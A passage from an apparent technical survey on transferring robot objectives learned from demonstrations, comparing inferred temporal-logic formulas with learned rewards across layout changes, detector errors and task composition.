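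Shah and colleagues included some variation of this kind in their simulated tasks. An agent had to visit marked points while avoiding five threats, which moved to new random positions for every demonstration. In one task the agent could visit five points in any order, and with ten or more demonstrations the most probable formula was correct. However, Shah and colleagues did not repeat the tasks with the threats in fixed positions, so the results do not show how much the variation helped.

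Varying the environment at random may also miss the difference that matters. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the learner could design new environments and ask for demonstrations in them, but they did not test this.

### Labelled failures

Another option is to show the learner runs labeled as failures, which rule out formulas that are too weak. They can't rule out a formula that is too strict, because it rejects every run that the true formula rejects. For example, only an acceptable run through the corner can rule out a formula that wrongly bans the corner.

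Failures can still help indirectly, because a learner that has them no longer needs to favor stricter formulas. It can look for the shortest formula that accepts the successes and rejects the failures. In the example, a run that never reaches the goal is enough to rule out "anything is allowed", and "eventually goal" is shorter than the same formula with a ban.

The 2019 model of Shah and colleagues accepts runs labelled as failures, but it still favours stricter formulas when a run succeeds. Each successful run that avoids the corner doubles the odds of adding the ban to "eventually goal", and each run that fails to reach the goal multiplies those odds by two thirds. With equal numbers of the two, the odds still rise. Shah and colleagues also applied the model to simulated air-combat exercises that an expert had labelled, and they report that its predictions agreed well with the expert's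 labels. Nobody knew the true formula for these exercises, so the test could not show whether the model had inferred spurious clauses.

An expert can also correct the objective directly. *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2020) describes a system that lets a demonstrator add requirements the demonstration did not show, such as safety rules. The system, which they tried on a PR-2 robot, then learns a movement that satisfies the added formula while staying close to the original demonstration. An expert could also delete a ban that makes no sense, if they notice it before the robot moves to a new building.

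### Acting on more than one formula

A learner like Shah and colleagues', which keeps a distribution over formulas, need not commit to the most probable one. If the stricter formula and "eventually goal" are the only two candidates, the information-gain model assigns them probabilities of about 0.81 and 0.19 after five demonstrations in the room with the wall. A robot could choose the policy most likely to satisfy the correct formula, given these probabilities.

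Suppose the new building has a route through the corner that always reaches the goal and a slower route around it that reaches the goal 60% of the time. The corner route has a 0.19 chance of satisfying the true formula, because it fails if the ban is real. The slower route has a 0.60 chance under either formula, so the robot avoids the corner. If only the corner route is open, it still has a 0.19 chance of success while waiting has none, so the robot goes through the corner instead of being indifferent between its options.

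That decision is right if the ban came from a wall, but dangerous if the corner contains a staircase. Waiting and breaking the ban count as equally bad in the calculation because both violate the stricter formula. The robot would do better to ask someone first.

### Faulty recordings

The formula can also be uncertain because sensor faults or lost data have corrupted the recordings. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) presents a method for this case. For each recording, the method lists every run that differs from it in at most a fixed number of yes-or-no facts. It then looks for the shortest formula that fits at least one run from each list, allowing a limited share of the recordings to be exceptions.

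In the main example, the true rule says that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four tests with corrupted recordings, the method inferred that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied. This reverses the rule and leaves out the temperature. A controller could satisfy it by never turning the air conditioning on, even when the room is hot and occupied.

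The method never recovered the exact rule in these four tests or in six others with different formulas. Fahim and colleagues report that its formulas were generally closer to the truth than those of an existing method, but describe the results as preliminary. Their approach also addresses a different problem from the one in the wall example, where even a perfectly accurate recording of a robot avoiding the corner doesn't show why it did so.

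### Asking about the runs that matter

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the learner asks questions instead. It keeps every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels received so far. It then computes a run on which its current best guess and a rival formula disagree, and asks a person whether that run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas. For the room with the wall, it could show a run that passes through the corner and ends at the goal. A "yes" would rule out any formula that bans the corner, however many earlier demonstrations had avoided it.

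Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher who always answered correctly. When the learner compared its guess with every rival formula, all 180 trials produced a formula that agreed with the target on every sequence of events the learner could ask about. The learner needed an average of 16.2 labels when it could ask about any sequence, and 12.5 when it could ask only about sequences that were possible in a particular simulated environment. Both figures include ten initial labels.

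The second kind of equivalence may not hold in a new environment. In the Taxi environment, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then eventually deliver them" agree on every possible run, because the taxi can't deliver anyone it has not picked up, so no question about a possible run can distinguish them. If a taxi in a new environment starts with a passenger already inside, the first formula lets it drive straight to the destination, but the second requires a pickup that may be impossible. Roy and Huang prove that, in general, questions confined to one environment can at best narrow the candidates to formulas that agree on every run possible there.

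Random testing in the training environment is even weaker. One version of the method requested fewer labels because it compared the guess with only three rivals at a time. It ended with a wrong formula in 135 runs in the simulated environments. Checking each of these formulas on 60 random runs exposed only 3 of them, and 300 random runs exposed 21. The formulas that passed disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs, but such runs could be common in another building.

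The teacher can also give hints about what kind of rule is missing. When the learner used correct hints to narrow the set of candidates, it needed up to 16% fewer labels. When the hints were wrong, narrowing the set could exclude the true rule along with spurious ones, and the success rate fell from 100% to between 54% and 74%, even though the learner compared every rival. The learner still found the target when it used wrong hints only to decide which rivals to compare first.

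For transfer, the most useful questions may be about runs that are possible in the new environment but not in the old one. A robot with a map of its new building could search the map for runs that satisfy some of its remaining formulas but not others, and ask about those runs before it starts work. Roy and Huang did not test this kind of transfer. They also assumed that the learner knew the size of the target formula to within one symbol, and they left for future work tests with human teachers, who sometimes give wrong answers.

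## What must be supplied again when the layout or the objects change?

A correctly inferred formula still needs a labelling function for each new building. The work needed to provide one depends mostly on what the propositions refer to.

### Three ways to write "avoid the red region"

Suppose a robot has learned to stay off a red mat that covers the floor from 2 to 4 metres along one wall and from 1 to 3 metres along the other. A learner could record the rule in terms of:

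- Coordinates: "always not (2 ≤ x ≤ 4 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 3)".
- Distance: "always d > 0", where d is the robot's distance from the nearest red region.
- Objects: "always, for every object, if the object is red then the robot is not on it".

The three formulas differ only if the mat moves or something else in the room is red. Otherwise, the same runs satisfy all three, and a random agent satisfies them equally often, so the information-gain score can't separate them.

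| Change | Coordinate formula | Distance formula | Object formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mat moves | Bans bare floor and allows the mat | Works once the robot measures d again | Works once the robot has the mat's new position |
| Someone adds a second red mat | Bans only the first mat | Works, because d refers to the nearest mat | Works if the robot's list of objects includes the second mat |
| Someone puts down a red bucket | Ignores the bucket | Works if the sensor for d also responds to buckets | Works if the list includes the bucket and its colour |

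The distance and object formulas can stay the same in all of these cases, but they depend on sensors that still work. For example, a detector trained only on flat red mats may not respond to a bucket.

It is also unclear whether the owner wants the robot to avoid the bucket. If the demonstrators stayed off the mat because it was wet with paint, the robot should avoid a puddle of blue paint but need not avoid a dry red bucket. The object formula determines whether the robot must avoid buckets, but no demonstration supports that result.

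The object formula is easier to extend than the distance formula. Suppose the owner wants the robot to stay 2 metres from red heaters and half a metre from other red objects. The designer would have to add a new feature to the distance formula, because the distance to the nearest red region doesn't show what the nearest object is. The designer would only have to add a condition to the object formula, although the robot would still have to recognise heaters.

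### The same features in a reward

A reward function can use these features too. A reward of −10 for every step with d = 0 still applies to the mat after it moves, and to a second mat. The penalty may be the wrong size for the new room, as in the slippery floor example, but it will apply in the right places. A reward of −10 for the mat's old coordinates fails in the same way as the coordinate formula.

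A fair comparison of formulas and rewards therefore has to give both the same features. If an experimenter tests a formula that uses distances against a reward that uses coordinates, the formula will do better when the mat moves, and swapping the features will reverse the result. The experimenter would learn little from either test about whether logical formulas or numerical rewards transfer better.

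*RoboScape-R* (2025) compared a hand-written reward with a learned one in a scene the learned reward had not been trained on. The hand-written reward still worked because it used the simulator's physical state, while the learned reward gave meaningless values. Both rewards were numerical, so the difference came from their inputs and training. The comparison used the reward curve of a single successful run, and a real robot has no simulator state to use.

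### Expert and learner with different bodies

Shared propositions make it possible to transfer a task between agents with different states and actions. Standard IRL does not apply directly here because it assumes that the expert and the learner have the same states and actions. *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a restraining bolt, a device with its own sensors that rewards a learning agent for satisfying a temporal formula.

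An expert plays an easy version of a game. The bolt's sensors turn each run into a sequence of propositions, and each run is labeled good or bad. An algorithm then builds an automaton that accepts the good runs and rejects the bad ones. The experimenters attach this automaton to a different agent, which plays a harder version and receives a reward when the automaton accepts.

| Game | Expert | Learner | Shared task |
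|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Fires bullets at the bricks | Bounces a ball off a paddle | Clear the columns from left to right |
| Sapientino | Moves up, down, left or right | Drives forwards or backwards and turns | Visit colours in a given order |
| Minecraft | Jumps straight to a resource or tool | Drives across a grid | Collect resources and use tools in sequence |

In Breakout, the bolt needs to detect only whether each column is complete, and its vocabulary doesn't include bullets or balls. The vocabulary also leaves out actions, so the learner can't infer a formula like "always, if in S, go left", which failed in the blocked-door example.

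De Giacomo and colleagues report that the learner mastered the task in all three games, but they give no success rates. They also labelled the runs using a formula they already knew, so they did not test whether an expert's own labels would be good enough.

When the algorithm queried a run that was not in the data, the experimenters' program labeled it acceptable. This default is the opposite of the preference for strict formulas in the previous section. It makes the automaton less likely to forbid something because of a coincidence in the data, but the automaton may allow a harmful run if no recorded failure resembles it.

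The bolt's sensors still have to work in both environments. If the new version of Sapientino used unfamiliar colours, someone would have to match each new colour to an old one.

### Formulas that mention objects

Ordinary temporal logic has no way to say "for every object", so a designer has to write a separate proposition for each object, or write a program that checks them all and returns yes or no. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) specifies rewards in a first-order temporal logic, whose formulas can include variables, arithmetic, and the phrases "for every" and "there exists".

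In their warehouse example, a robot has to reach a particular box. A single statement combines three conditions: the robot is within distance r of the box, the box's ID is H123, and the box weighs less than 10. With ordinary propositions, the designer would need to write code for each check.

To turn such a formula into a reward, the method replaces each first-order statement with a letter and builds an automaton that reads the letters. A general-purpose logic solver acts as the labelling function, using the current measurements at every step to work out which statements are true. For a parking task, the formula refers to the target by named constants such as x_a and y_a. If the parking space moves, the user enters two new numbers and doesn't have to change the formula.

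The method replaces hand-written checks with a solver, which can check, for example, whether a weight is below 10. The robot still needs a scale or an inventory database to supply the weight.

The logic also restricts where "for every" can go. A designer can write "always, every red object is at least half a metre away", because each check concerns a single moment, but not "for every red object, the robot eventually visits it", because the robot visits different objects at different times. The designer can get around this by adding a record of visits to the state and writing "eventually, every red object is marked as visited". Olivieri and colleagues also exclude statements that compare a measurement with its value at the next step, because the full logic is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every question about its formulas. Some kinds of arithmetic cause the same problem when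 combined with "for every", and the designer then has to do without "for every".

Their experiments measure how well agents learn from these rewards, which are rare because the agent receives one only when it completes the task. Two techniques generate extra training data. One replays each step as if the automaton had been in a different state, and the other treats the place a failed run reached as the goal. On one of the harder parking tasks, across 20 runs, agents learned a successful policy only with both techniques. The researchers wrote the formulas by hand and trained a policy for each task, so the experiments do not measure how well an inferred formula transfers to new objects.

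### A fact about the world or a reading from a sensor

Two formulas can look identical and still describe different tasks, because their propositions can refer to different things. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, distinguish propositions about the true state, about the robot's actions and observations, and about which states the robot considers possible.

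In one of their examples, a robot without sensors starts somewhere in a corridor of ten cells and must visit cell 1 at some point. As a statement about the true state, the task is "eventually cell 1". But suppose the robot only moves right. It has done the task if it started in cell 1 but not if it started in cell 2, and its record of actions is the same in both cases, so no formula about actions and observations can express the task.

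The formula "always clean" may mean that the floor is clean or that the dirt sensor reads "clean". The distinction matters when a robot gets new sensors or moves to a new house. A sensor that works on pale tiles may miss dust on a dark carpet, and the robot would then satisfy the formula about its sensor while the floor was dirty.

### Learning the detectors from data

A designer can train detectors instead of writing them by hand. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded runs in which every step has labels for a fixed set of propositions, such as "the red box is lifted", and trains a neural network to predict these labels. A user can then write any reward machine over the same propositions, and the agent computes its own rewards from the network's predictions. The agent trains a new policy for each task, so the method transfers the objective but does not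 immediately execute an unseen formula.

Rewards for long tasks are rare, so the agent also learns how close it is to making each proposition true or false. It combines these estimates into an approximate potential for the whole task. For example, an agent near a red circle and a blue triangle may get a high value for "red triangle" even if there isn't one nearby. The estimates affect the reward only through potential-based shaping, so such errors can slow learning but don't change the task.

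Li and colleagues tested the method on a grid of coloured shapes in random positions and on a simulated robot arm with three boxes and two drawers. They compared it with a network trained directly on the rewards for each test task, without separate detectors. Both learned from the same recorded runs. The scores below use the true labels and average five training runs.

| Task | Best recorded run | With learned detectors | With a reward network |
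|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green and a blue triangle repeatedly | 3 | 5.36 | 0 |
| Visit red, blue and green objects in order, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Lift the red box and hold it up | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| Find the green box, in a drawer if necessary, and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

The agent also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recorded run involved more than one box. In the robot environment, policies trained with the reward network scored well by that network's measure but close to zero by the true labels.

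This is strong evidence for learning propositions separately when data are limited. It is weaker evidence for preferring formulas to reward functions, because one method received the task's structure as a reward machine while the other had to learn it from examples. A reward machine is also a reward function, and its detectors would be just as useful to a learner that inferred numerical rewards.

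All the test tasks used the original vocabulary. To give the robot a task about a yellow box, someone would have to label examples of yellow boxes and retrain the detectors. A hand-written program supplied the labels, and such a program is easy to provide in a simulator but hard in a kitchen.

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) uses no labels. A network converts each observation into probabilities for a small set of symbols, and two learned tables represent the automaton's transitions and rewards. The method trains all three together to predict the rewards the agent received, and gives the policy the estimated automaton state as a memory.

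Dewidar and Umili tested the method on navigation tasks with either the agent's coordinates or a 64-by-64-pixel image as input, running each method five times. Theirs generally earned more reward than a recurrent neural network, especially on tasks with items that the agent always had to avoid. They report the results only as learning curves. They gave the method the correct number of symbols, five, which a designer would often not know.

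These symbols have no names. Swapping symbols 2 and 4 throughout the model would leave its predictions unchanged, so a person has to inspect the model to find out which one means lava. The method also needs the task's reward during training, so it could not relearn its symbols in a new environment that provides no reward. The experiments did not test the method after a change of environment.

### How small detector errors add up

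Suppose a robot never touches lava, but its detector gives a false alarm with probability ε at each step, independently of other steps. The detector will record a violation of "always not lava" within T steps with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

| False alarms | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 steps | 63% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 steps | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 steps | 1% | 5% | 10% |

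A detector that is right on 99% of steps rejects most safe runs of 100 steps. To accept 95% of safe runs of 1,000 steps, a detector can give a false alarm only about once in 19,500 steps. A detector that was accurate enough for a small flat may be useless in a warehouse, where runs are longer, even if its error rate per step is no higher.

A single false detection can satisfy an "eventually" formula. If a charger detector has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, a robot that never charges has about a 63% chance of getting credit for charging within 100 steps.

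The errors also change what the robot learns to do. Suppose the task is "not lava until charger" and the lava detector never misses real lava but gives a false alarm on 1% of steps. A completely safe 20-step route then counts as a success with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, while a five-step route with a 10% chance of slipping into lava counts as a success with probability 0.9 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.86. The robot therefore learns to take the dangerous route. The false alarms have the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99.

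A numerical penalty based on the same detector can lead to the same mistake. With a penalty of 10 for each detected step on lava, false alarms add an average penalty of 0.1 per step. The 15 extra steps on the safe route therefore add 1.5 to the expected penalty, more than the 1 added by a 10% chance of one real step on lava. After a false alarm, however, the robot can still earn the reward for reaching the charger, whereas the automaton stays in its failed state.

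The designer could require two detections in a row before recording a violation. The chance of rejecting a safe run of 100 steps then falls from 63% to about 1%, but crossing a single lava tile in one step is no longer recorded as a violation.

Real errors are rarely independent. A camera might mistake the same glossy tile for lava every time, or miss lava in the same dark corner. Missed lava is dangerous because an agent that learns by trial and error may find the corner and use it as a shortcut. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) found that agents trained with simple methods tended to exploit errors in their own models, causing failed tasks and unsafe behaviour. The paper proposed estimating the state of the reward machine directly, instead of treating each proposition separately.

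### The same sensor in a larger building

A detection can also mean less in a new layout even if the sensor has not changed. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which contain coffee machines. The robot's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is a machine and when there isn't. When it reports coffee, the probability that there really is a machine is

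(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

Coffee machines are so rare that about a third of the sensor's reports of one are false alarms. In a building with ten times as many cells and still only two machines, the probability that a report is correct falls from 0.65 to about 0.16. A robot that kept using 0.65 would trust these reports far too much, so someone has to estimate again how common each proposition is in the new building.

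Detector errors also affect task inference, since a learner that treats every label as correct may build the wrong reward machine. Parac and colleagues' method uses the detector's probabilities to sample several possible versions of each run, then searches for a simple machine that fits the more certain versions well. While acting, the agent keeps a probability for each state of the machine, and it learns a new machine when the current one no longer seems to fit its runs.

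They report that agents using this method performed about as well as agents with hand-written reward machines, and better than recurrent networks. But the method assumes the agent always knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded. A person could supply this information during training, but would have to supply it again if the agent needed to learn a new reward machine elsewhere.

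### Reward models trained on many robots

Another approach is to train one large reward model on videos of many robots and tasks, so that a new scene may not need a new reward. The user supplies an instruction in words, and the model estimates from video how much of the task the robot has completed.

*RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which take both images and text, on scoring a robot's final progress from 1 to 5. The paper's own model did best, with an average error of 0.665 points. But accuracy depended heavily on the robot and the scene. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's flagship model, had an average error of 0.37 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.49 on a set where the robot moved objects without gripping them.

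Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a reward model on more than a million runs, including failures, by 21 kinds of robot. They tested it on 976 new runs from three institutions by six kinds of robot, three of which were absent from the training data.

On successful runs, the correlation between Robometer's reward and elapsed time was 0.94, but a model that ignored the video and counted frames would have scored 1. A more useful test is whether a model ranks failed, partly successful and successful runs in the right order. On this test, Robometer scored 0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means it ordered about 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. Two versions of RoboReward scored 0.50 and 0.47. A version of Robometer trained only to predict progress scored 0.93 on the correlation but only 0.31 on the ranking.

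Liang and colleagues then used the rewards to improve a real robot's policy. On a single-stage task, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest reward when the robot picked up the wrong object. As in the bucket example, the reward model has to identify which object the task is about before it can judge progress.

They also tested Robometer's failure detection on 100 runs in scenes absent from the training data. Its average F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.81. The score ranged from 0.94 for moving a banana to 0.58 for folding a towel. At this level of accuracy, a robot in a new home would still need someone to check its work.

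A later paper, *D&A* (2026), describes a task where Robometer gave a success and a similar-looking failure nearly the same reward. The robot had to hit the enter key, and only a small change on the screen showed whether it had succeeded. The paper's own method, which separates describing a video from assessing it, distinguished the success from the failure. A formula such as "eventually enter" would need a detector that could pick up the same change.

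## Can learned formulas and learned rewards be combined into new tasks?

People rarely teach a robot everything at once. One person might show it how to reach a charger, and another might later show it how to behave on a wet floor. The robot then has to do both, preferably without demonstrations of every combination. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give this need to combine tasks as a main reason for learning formulas, since logic has fixed rules for combining them, while people combine learned rewards ad hoc.

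### And, or and if

Suppose each formula gives a run a score of 1 if the run satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Three simple operations on the scores A and B then define new tasks:

| New task | Score of the run | What a score of 1 guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | min(A, B) | The run satisfies both |
| A or B | max(A, B) | The run satisfies at least one |
| If A, then B | max(1 − A, B) | The run violates A or satisfies B |

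The "and" rule matters most for safety. If A bans lava and the labels are correct, every run that satisfies "A and B" avoids it, whatever B requires and whichever building the robot is in. Nobody has to choose a weight for avoiding lava.

"Or" lets the robot choose, and it will probably pick the easier task. "If" has a loophole, because a robot can satisfy "if you take a cup, wash a cup" by leaving every cup alone. "If" also ignores order, so washing a cup first and taking another one later also satisfies the instruction. To enforce the order, the designer has to put the condition inside an "always", as in "always, if you take a cup, eventually wash it".

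These guarantees apply to single runs. If one policy satisfies A and B with probability 0.95 each, it satisfies both together with probability at least 0.90. But if the two figures come from different policies, they give no lower bound for the combination, because the best policy for A may always violate B.

### A learned rule joined to a handwritten one

The search through 930 candidate formulas on the coloured grid also tested the "and" rule, because each candidate combined a rule the robot already had with one possible extra rule. The researchers wrote the known rule, "reach a charger without touching lava", by hand.

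The search recovered the intended extra rule exactly. After touching water, the robot must stand on a drying tile before it steps on a charger. Checking every candidate would have taken about 5.5 times as much work. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also confirmed that some runs satisfy both rules.

The experiment shows that a learner can add an inferred rule to an existing one. It did not test combining two inferred rules, and the demonstrations showed the whole task, so the learner never had to assemble a task from parts learned separately.

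The paper also says that the combined formula still works after a change such as removing a charger. That follows from the meaning of "and", provided some run in the new grid satisfies both rules. However, the researchers did not measure a robot's performance in a changed grid.

Joining inferred rules with "and" also preserves their mistakes. If one rule wrongly bans a corner, every task that includes the rule also bans that corner. If a task combines five inferred rules, and each independently has a 10% chance of containing a false ban, the task has a 41% chance of containing at least one.

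### Adding two rewards

The usual way to combine two rewards is to add them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues object that the resulting behaviour depends on the relative scales of the rewards and on the discount factor.

Suppose a robot has learned from one set of demonstrations a reward of 1 for reaching a charger, and from another a reward of −1 for each step on lava. It can reach the charger in three steps, with the second on lava, or in eight steps that avoid lava. The table shows each route's return when the two rewards are added, both as learned and with the charger reward multiplied by 10.

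| Charger reward | Discount factor | Lava route | Clean route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.08 | 0.43 | Clean |
| 10 | 0.9 | 6.48 | 4.30 | Lava |
| 10 | 0.99 | 8.72 | 9.23 | Clean |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the robot stops meeting the safety requirement once the charger reward exceeds about 2.7. Each reward produces the right behaviour on its own at any positive scale, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

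Demonstrations don't determine the scales of learned rewards either. If the demonstrators never make mistakes, any positive multiple of a reward fits equally well. In the maximum entropy model, the scale measures how consistently the demonstrator chose the better run. If a careful person demonstrates charging and a clumsy one demonstrates avoiding lava, the charger reward will come out too large relative to the lava penalty.

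Potential shaping is less of a problem. If two rewards contain shaping from potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂, their sum contains shaping from Φ₁ + Φ₂, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A robot can also safely add two advantage functions in the environment where it learned them, provided it trains a new policy on the sum. The sum fails when the dynamics change, just as a single advantage function does.

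### Averaging the values of two trained policies

A robot with a new formula or a new sum of rewards normally has to plan or train again. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, showed how to skip most of that work. They train a policy for each reward using soft Q-learning, which maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness. This gives a Q-function for each task, and they average the two:

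Q(s, a) = ½ (Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a))

The combined policy then picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the weight of the randomness bonus.

The average of the two Q-functions is never lower than the true optimal Q-function for the average of the two rewards. It can be higher, by an amount that depends on how much the two policies disagree in the states ahead. So the method works best when each policy leaves open the choices that affect the other's task. In one simulated task, one policy pushed a cylinder to a given x position, with any y position allowed, and another pushed it to a given y position, with any x allowed. For three targets, the combined policies missed by an average of 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15, compared with 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 for policies trained directly on the combined tasks.

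Haarnoja and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm, with one policy for stacking Lego blocks and another for avoiding an obstacle. Using the stacking policy alone, the arm hit the obstacle in all ten runs but still stacked the blocks in three of them. Using the avoidance policy alone, it never stacked the blocks. With the combined policy, it stacked the blocks and avoided the obstacle in all ten runs. The obstacle was always in the same place, so the experiment tested combining skills rather than coping with a new layout.

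The method can fail when the policies disagree later. Suppose a robot must choose between two rooms. Room A has two doors, one worth 10 on the first task and 0 on the second, and the other worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second. Room B is worth 6 on both tasks. If we ignore discounting and the randomness bonus, both Q-functions give room A a value of 10, so their average is also 10 and the robot goes there. But it can use only one door, so its average reward across the two tasks is 5, less than the 6 it would have received in room B.

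Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, call this error optimism. They correct it by learning how much reward will be lost because the policies disagree, then subtracting that from the average. In the example, this removes the extra 5 from room A. In principle, the corrected policy is optimal for any weighted average of two rewards if both original policies are optimal and both tasks have the same dynamics. However, the correction depends on the weights and becomes much harder to learn with more than two tasks.

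Even with a perfect correction, the resulting policy is the best one for a weighted average of rewards, so it may still trade safety for speed. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that, for soft-optimal composition in general, a bound on lost reward does not rule out entering the lava.

### Rewards that combine like logic

Rewards can obey logical rules exactly if the tasks are simple enough. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that end when the agent reaches one of a fixed set of goals. They make the following assumptions:

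- All tasks have the same states, actions and dynamics, and actions have deterministic outcomes.
- The rewards of different tasks differ only at the goals.
- Each goal has one of two rewards, a high one if the task wants that goal and a low one if it doesn't.

"And" then takes the lower of two rewards at each goal, "or" takes the higher, and "not" swaps the high and low values.

Averaging two rewards does not give "and". Suppose an agent should find a blue square. The "blue" reward is 2 for a blue object and 0 for any other, the "square" reward is 2 for a square and 0 for any other shape, and each step subtracts 0.1. A blue circle is three steps away and a blue square is 15 steps away. Averaging the two rewards gives the circle 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the square 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the agent goes to the circle. Using the lower of the two rewards instead gives the circle 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 and leaves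 the square at 0.5, so the agent goes to the square.

To act on a new task without training, the agent also needs to know how to reach goals it had no reason to visit before. An ordinary Q-function for "blue" may contain only the value of going to the nearest blue object. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore learn a separate value for every goal, with a large penalty for ending at a different one. In a small four-room world, an agent that had learned only "go to a top room" and "go to a left room" could solve all 16 tasks that can be made from the four goals. In a video game, an agent trained to collect blue objects and to collect squares could then collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both.

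*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that the method needs even less training. Under these assumptions, a task is a set of wanted goals, so the agent only has to learn each goal's values once as wanted and once as unwanted, which takes two value functions however many goals there are.

They also prove that this fails when outcomes are random. Suppose one action reaches goal 1 with probability 0.6, another reaches goal 2 with probability 0.6, and a third reaches one goal or the other, each with probability 0.45. The third action is best for "goal 1 or goal 2" because it succeeds 90% of the time. But the method scores an action by the best single goal it could pursue, so it chooses one of the first two and succeeds only 60% of the time. In the worst case, every set of goals has a different best action, and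 the number of sets doubles with each added goal.

In an experiment with 16 rooms, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof made the agent move in the wrong direction with a probability of up to 0.5. They retrained the value functions for each probability. The combined policies stayed close to optimal when these errors in movement were rare, but got further from optimal as the errors became more common.

The Boolean task algebra shows that tasks can be combined exactly without a temporal formula, as long as their rewards take only two values. A formula also gives each run one of two values. However, because the tasks' rewards can differ only at the goals, the algebra can't turn "reach the charger" into "reach the charger without touching lava on the way". Its value functions also depend on the training environment's dynamics, so if someone closes a corridor, the agent has to learn new ones. With a combined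 formula, only the plan has to change.

### Reusing the shape of a formula

Two tasks can also be related without sharing any exact rule. In the main example of *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Topcu, 2019), a robot on a 9-by-9 grid must reach a green region, stay there for at least 4 steps, and get to a yellow region within 40 steps. In the second task, the regions are in different places and the robot must stay in the green one for at least 5 steps. The robot doesn't know where the regions are in either task.

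Xu and Topcu call the second task logically transferable from the first if formulas of the same shape fit the data from both. Two formulas have the same shape if they have the same number of clauses, arranged in the same way, with the same temporal operators, though the regions and times may differ. The second task's formula may also join several copies of that shape with "or".

Their procedure begins with 10,000 episodes of ordinary trial and error in each environment. The robot labels some of these episodes as good or bad by the reward it received, and infers a timed formula for the first task. It then keeps that formula's operators and searches for regions and times that fit the second task. If it finds a good enough fit, it builds a timed automaton, which has clocks as well as states, and uses this as a memory while it trains.

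The robot can also start from the Q-values it learned on the first task. For each situation in the second task, it looks up the most similar one in the first, which is at the same stage of the task and has the closest clock readings and the closest position relative to the region the robot has to reach next.

| Training method for the second task | Average episodes to reach the optimal policy |
|---|---|
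| Remembering only the last five states | 834,590 |
| Using the inferred formula as memory | 13,850 |
| Using the formula and Q-values from the first task | 2,220 |

The formula made training about 60 times faster, and the old Q-values made it about 6 times faster again, reducing it from 13,850 episodes to 2,220. The 2,220 can't include the 10,000 episodes that the robot needed to infer the formula. If the 13,850 doesn't include them either, the totals are 23,850 and 12,220, so the old Q-values roughly halved the number of episodes. Training on the first task took more episodes on top of these totals.

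In another experiment, the robot moved from a 5-by-5 grid to a 7-by-7 grid and had to keep returning to a blue region. The old Q-values helped early on. The robot passed a reward of 1,000 after 610 episodes with them, compared with 1,540 without them, but it needed about 6,000 episodes to reach the optimal policy either way. The robot that remembered only five states had not reached the optimal policy after 2 million episodes.

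The results are good evidence that the right memory speeds up learning, but weaker evidence that an inferred objective transfers, because the robot inferred a new formula from data in the second environment and still received that environment's reward. A robot with only demonstrations from the first environment could not use this procedure.

### Conflicts and growing automata

Sensible rules may be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a wet robot is 6 steps from a charger, and the only drying tile is 8 steps away in the other direction, 13 steps from the charger. The robot can satisfy "reach the charger within 10 steps" by going straight there, or "dry off before charging" by going to the tile first, but it can't satisfy both because going to the tile first takes 21 steps.

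Software can detect a contradiction such as "always not lava and eventually lava" from the formulas alone. The conflict over drying depends on the layout, so someone has to check for it again in each building. If the rules do conflict, as in the building where lava surrounds the only charger, the formula doesn't specify which rule to relax.

Combining formulas also makes planning harder. To track "A and B", the planner can run the two automata side by side, and the number of combined states can be as large as the product of their sizes. If a robot must visit ten rooms in any order, the automaton needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each possible set of rooms already visited. On a grid of 100 tiles, that makes 102,400 pairs of environment state and automaton state. With 20 rooms, the same grid has about 105 million pairs. If the order is fixed, ten rooms need only 11 automaton states.

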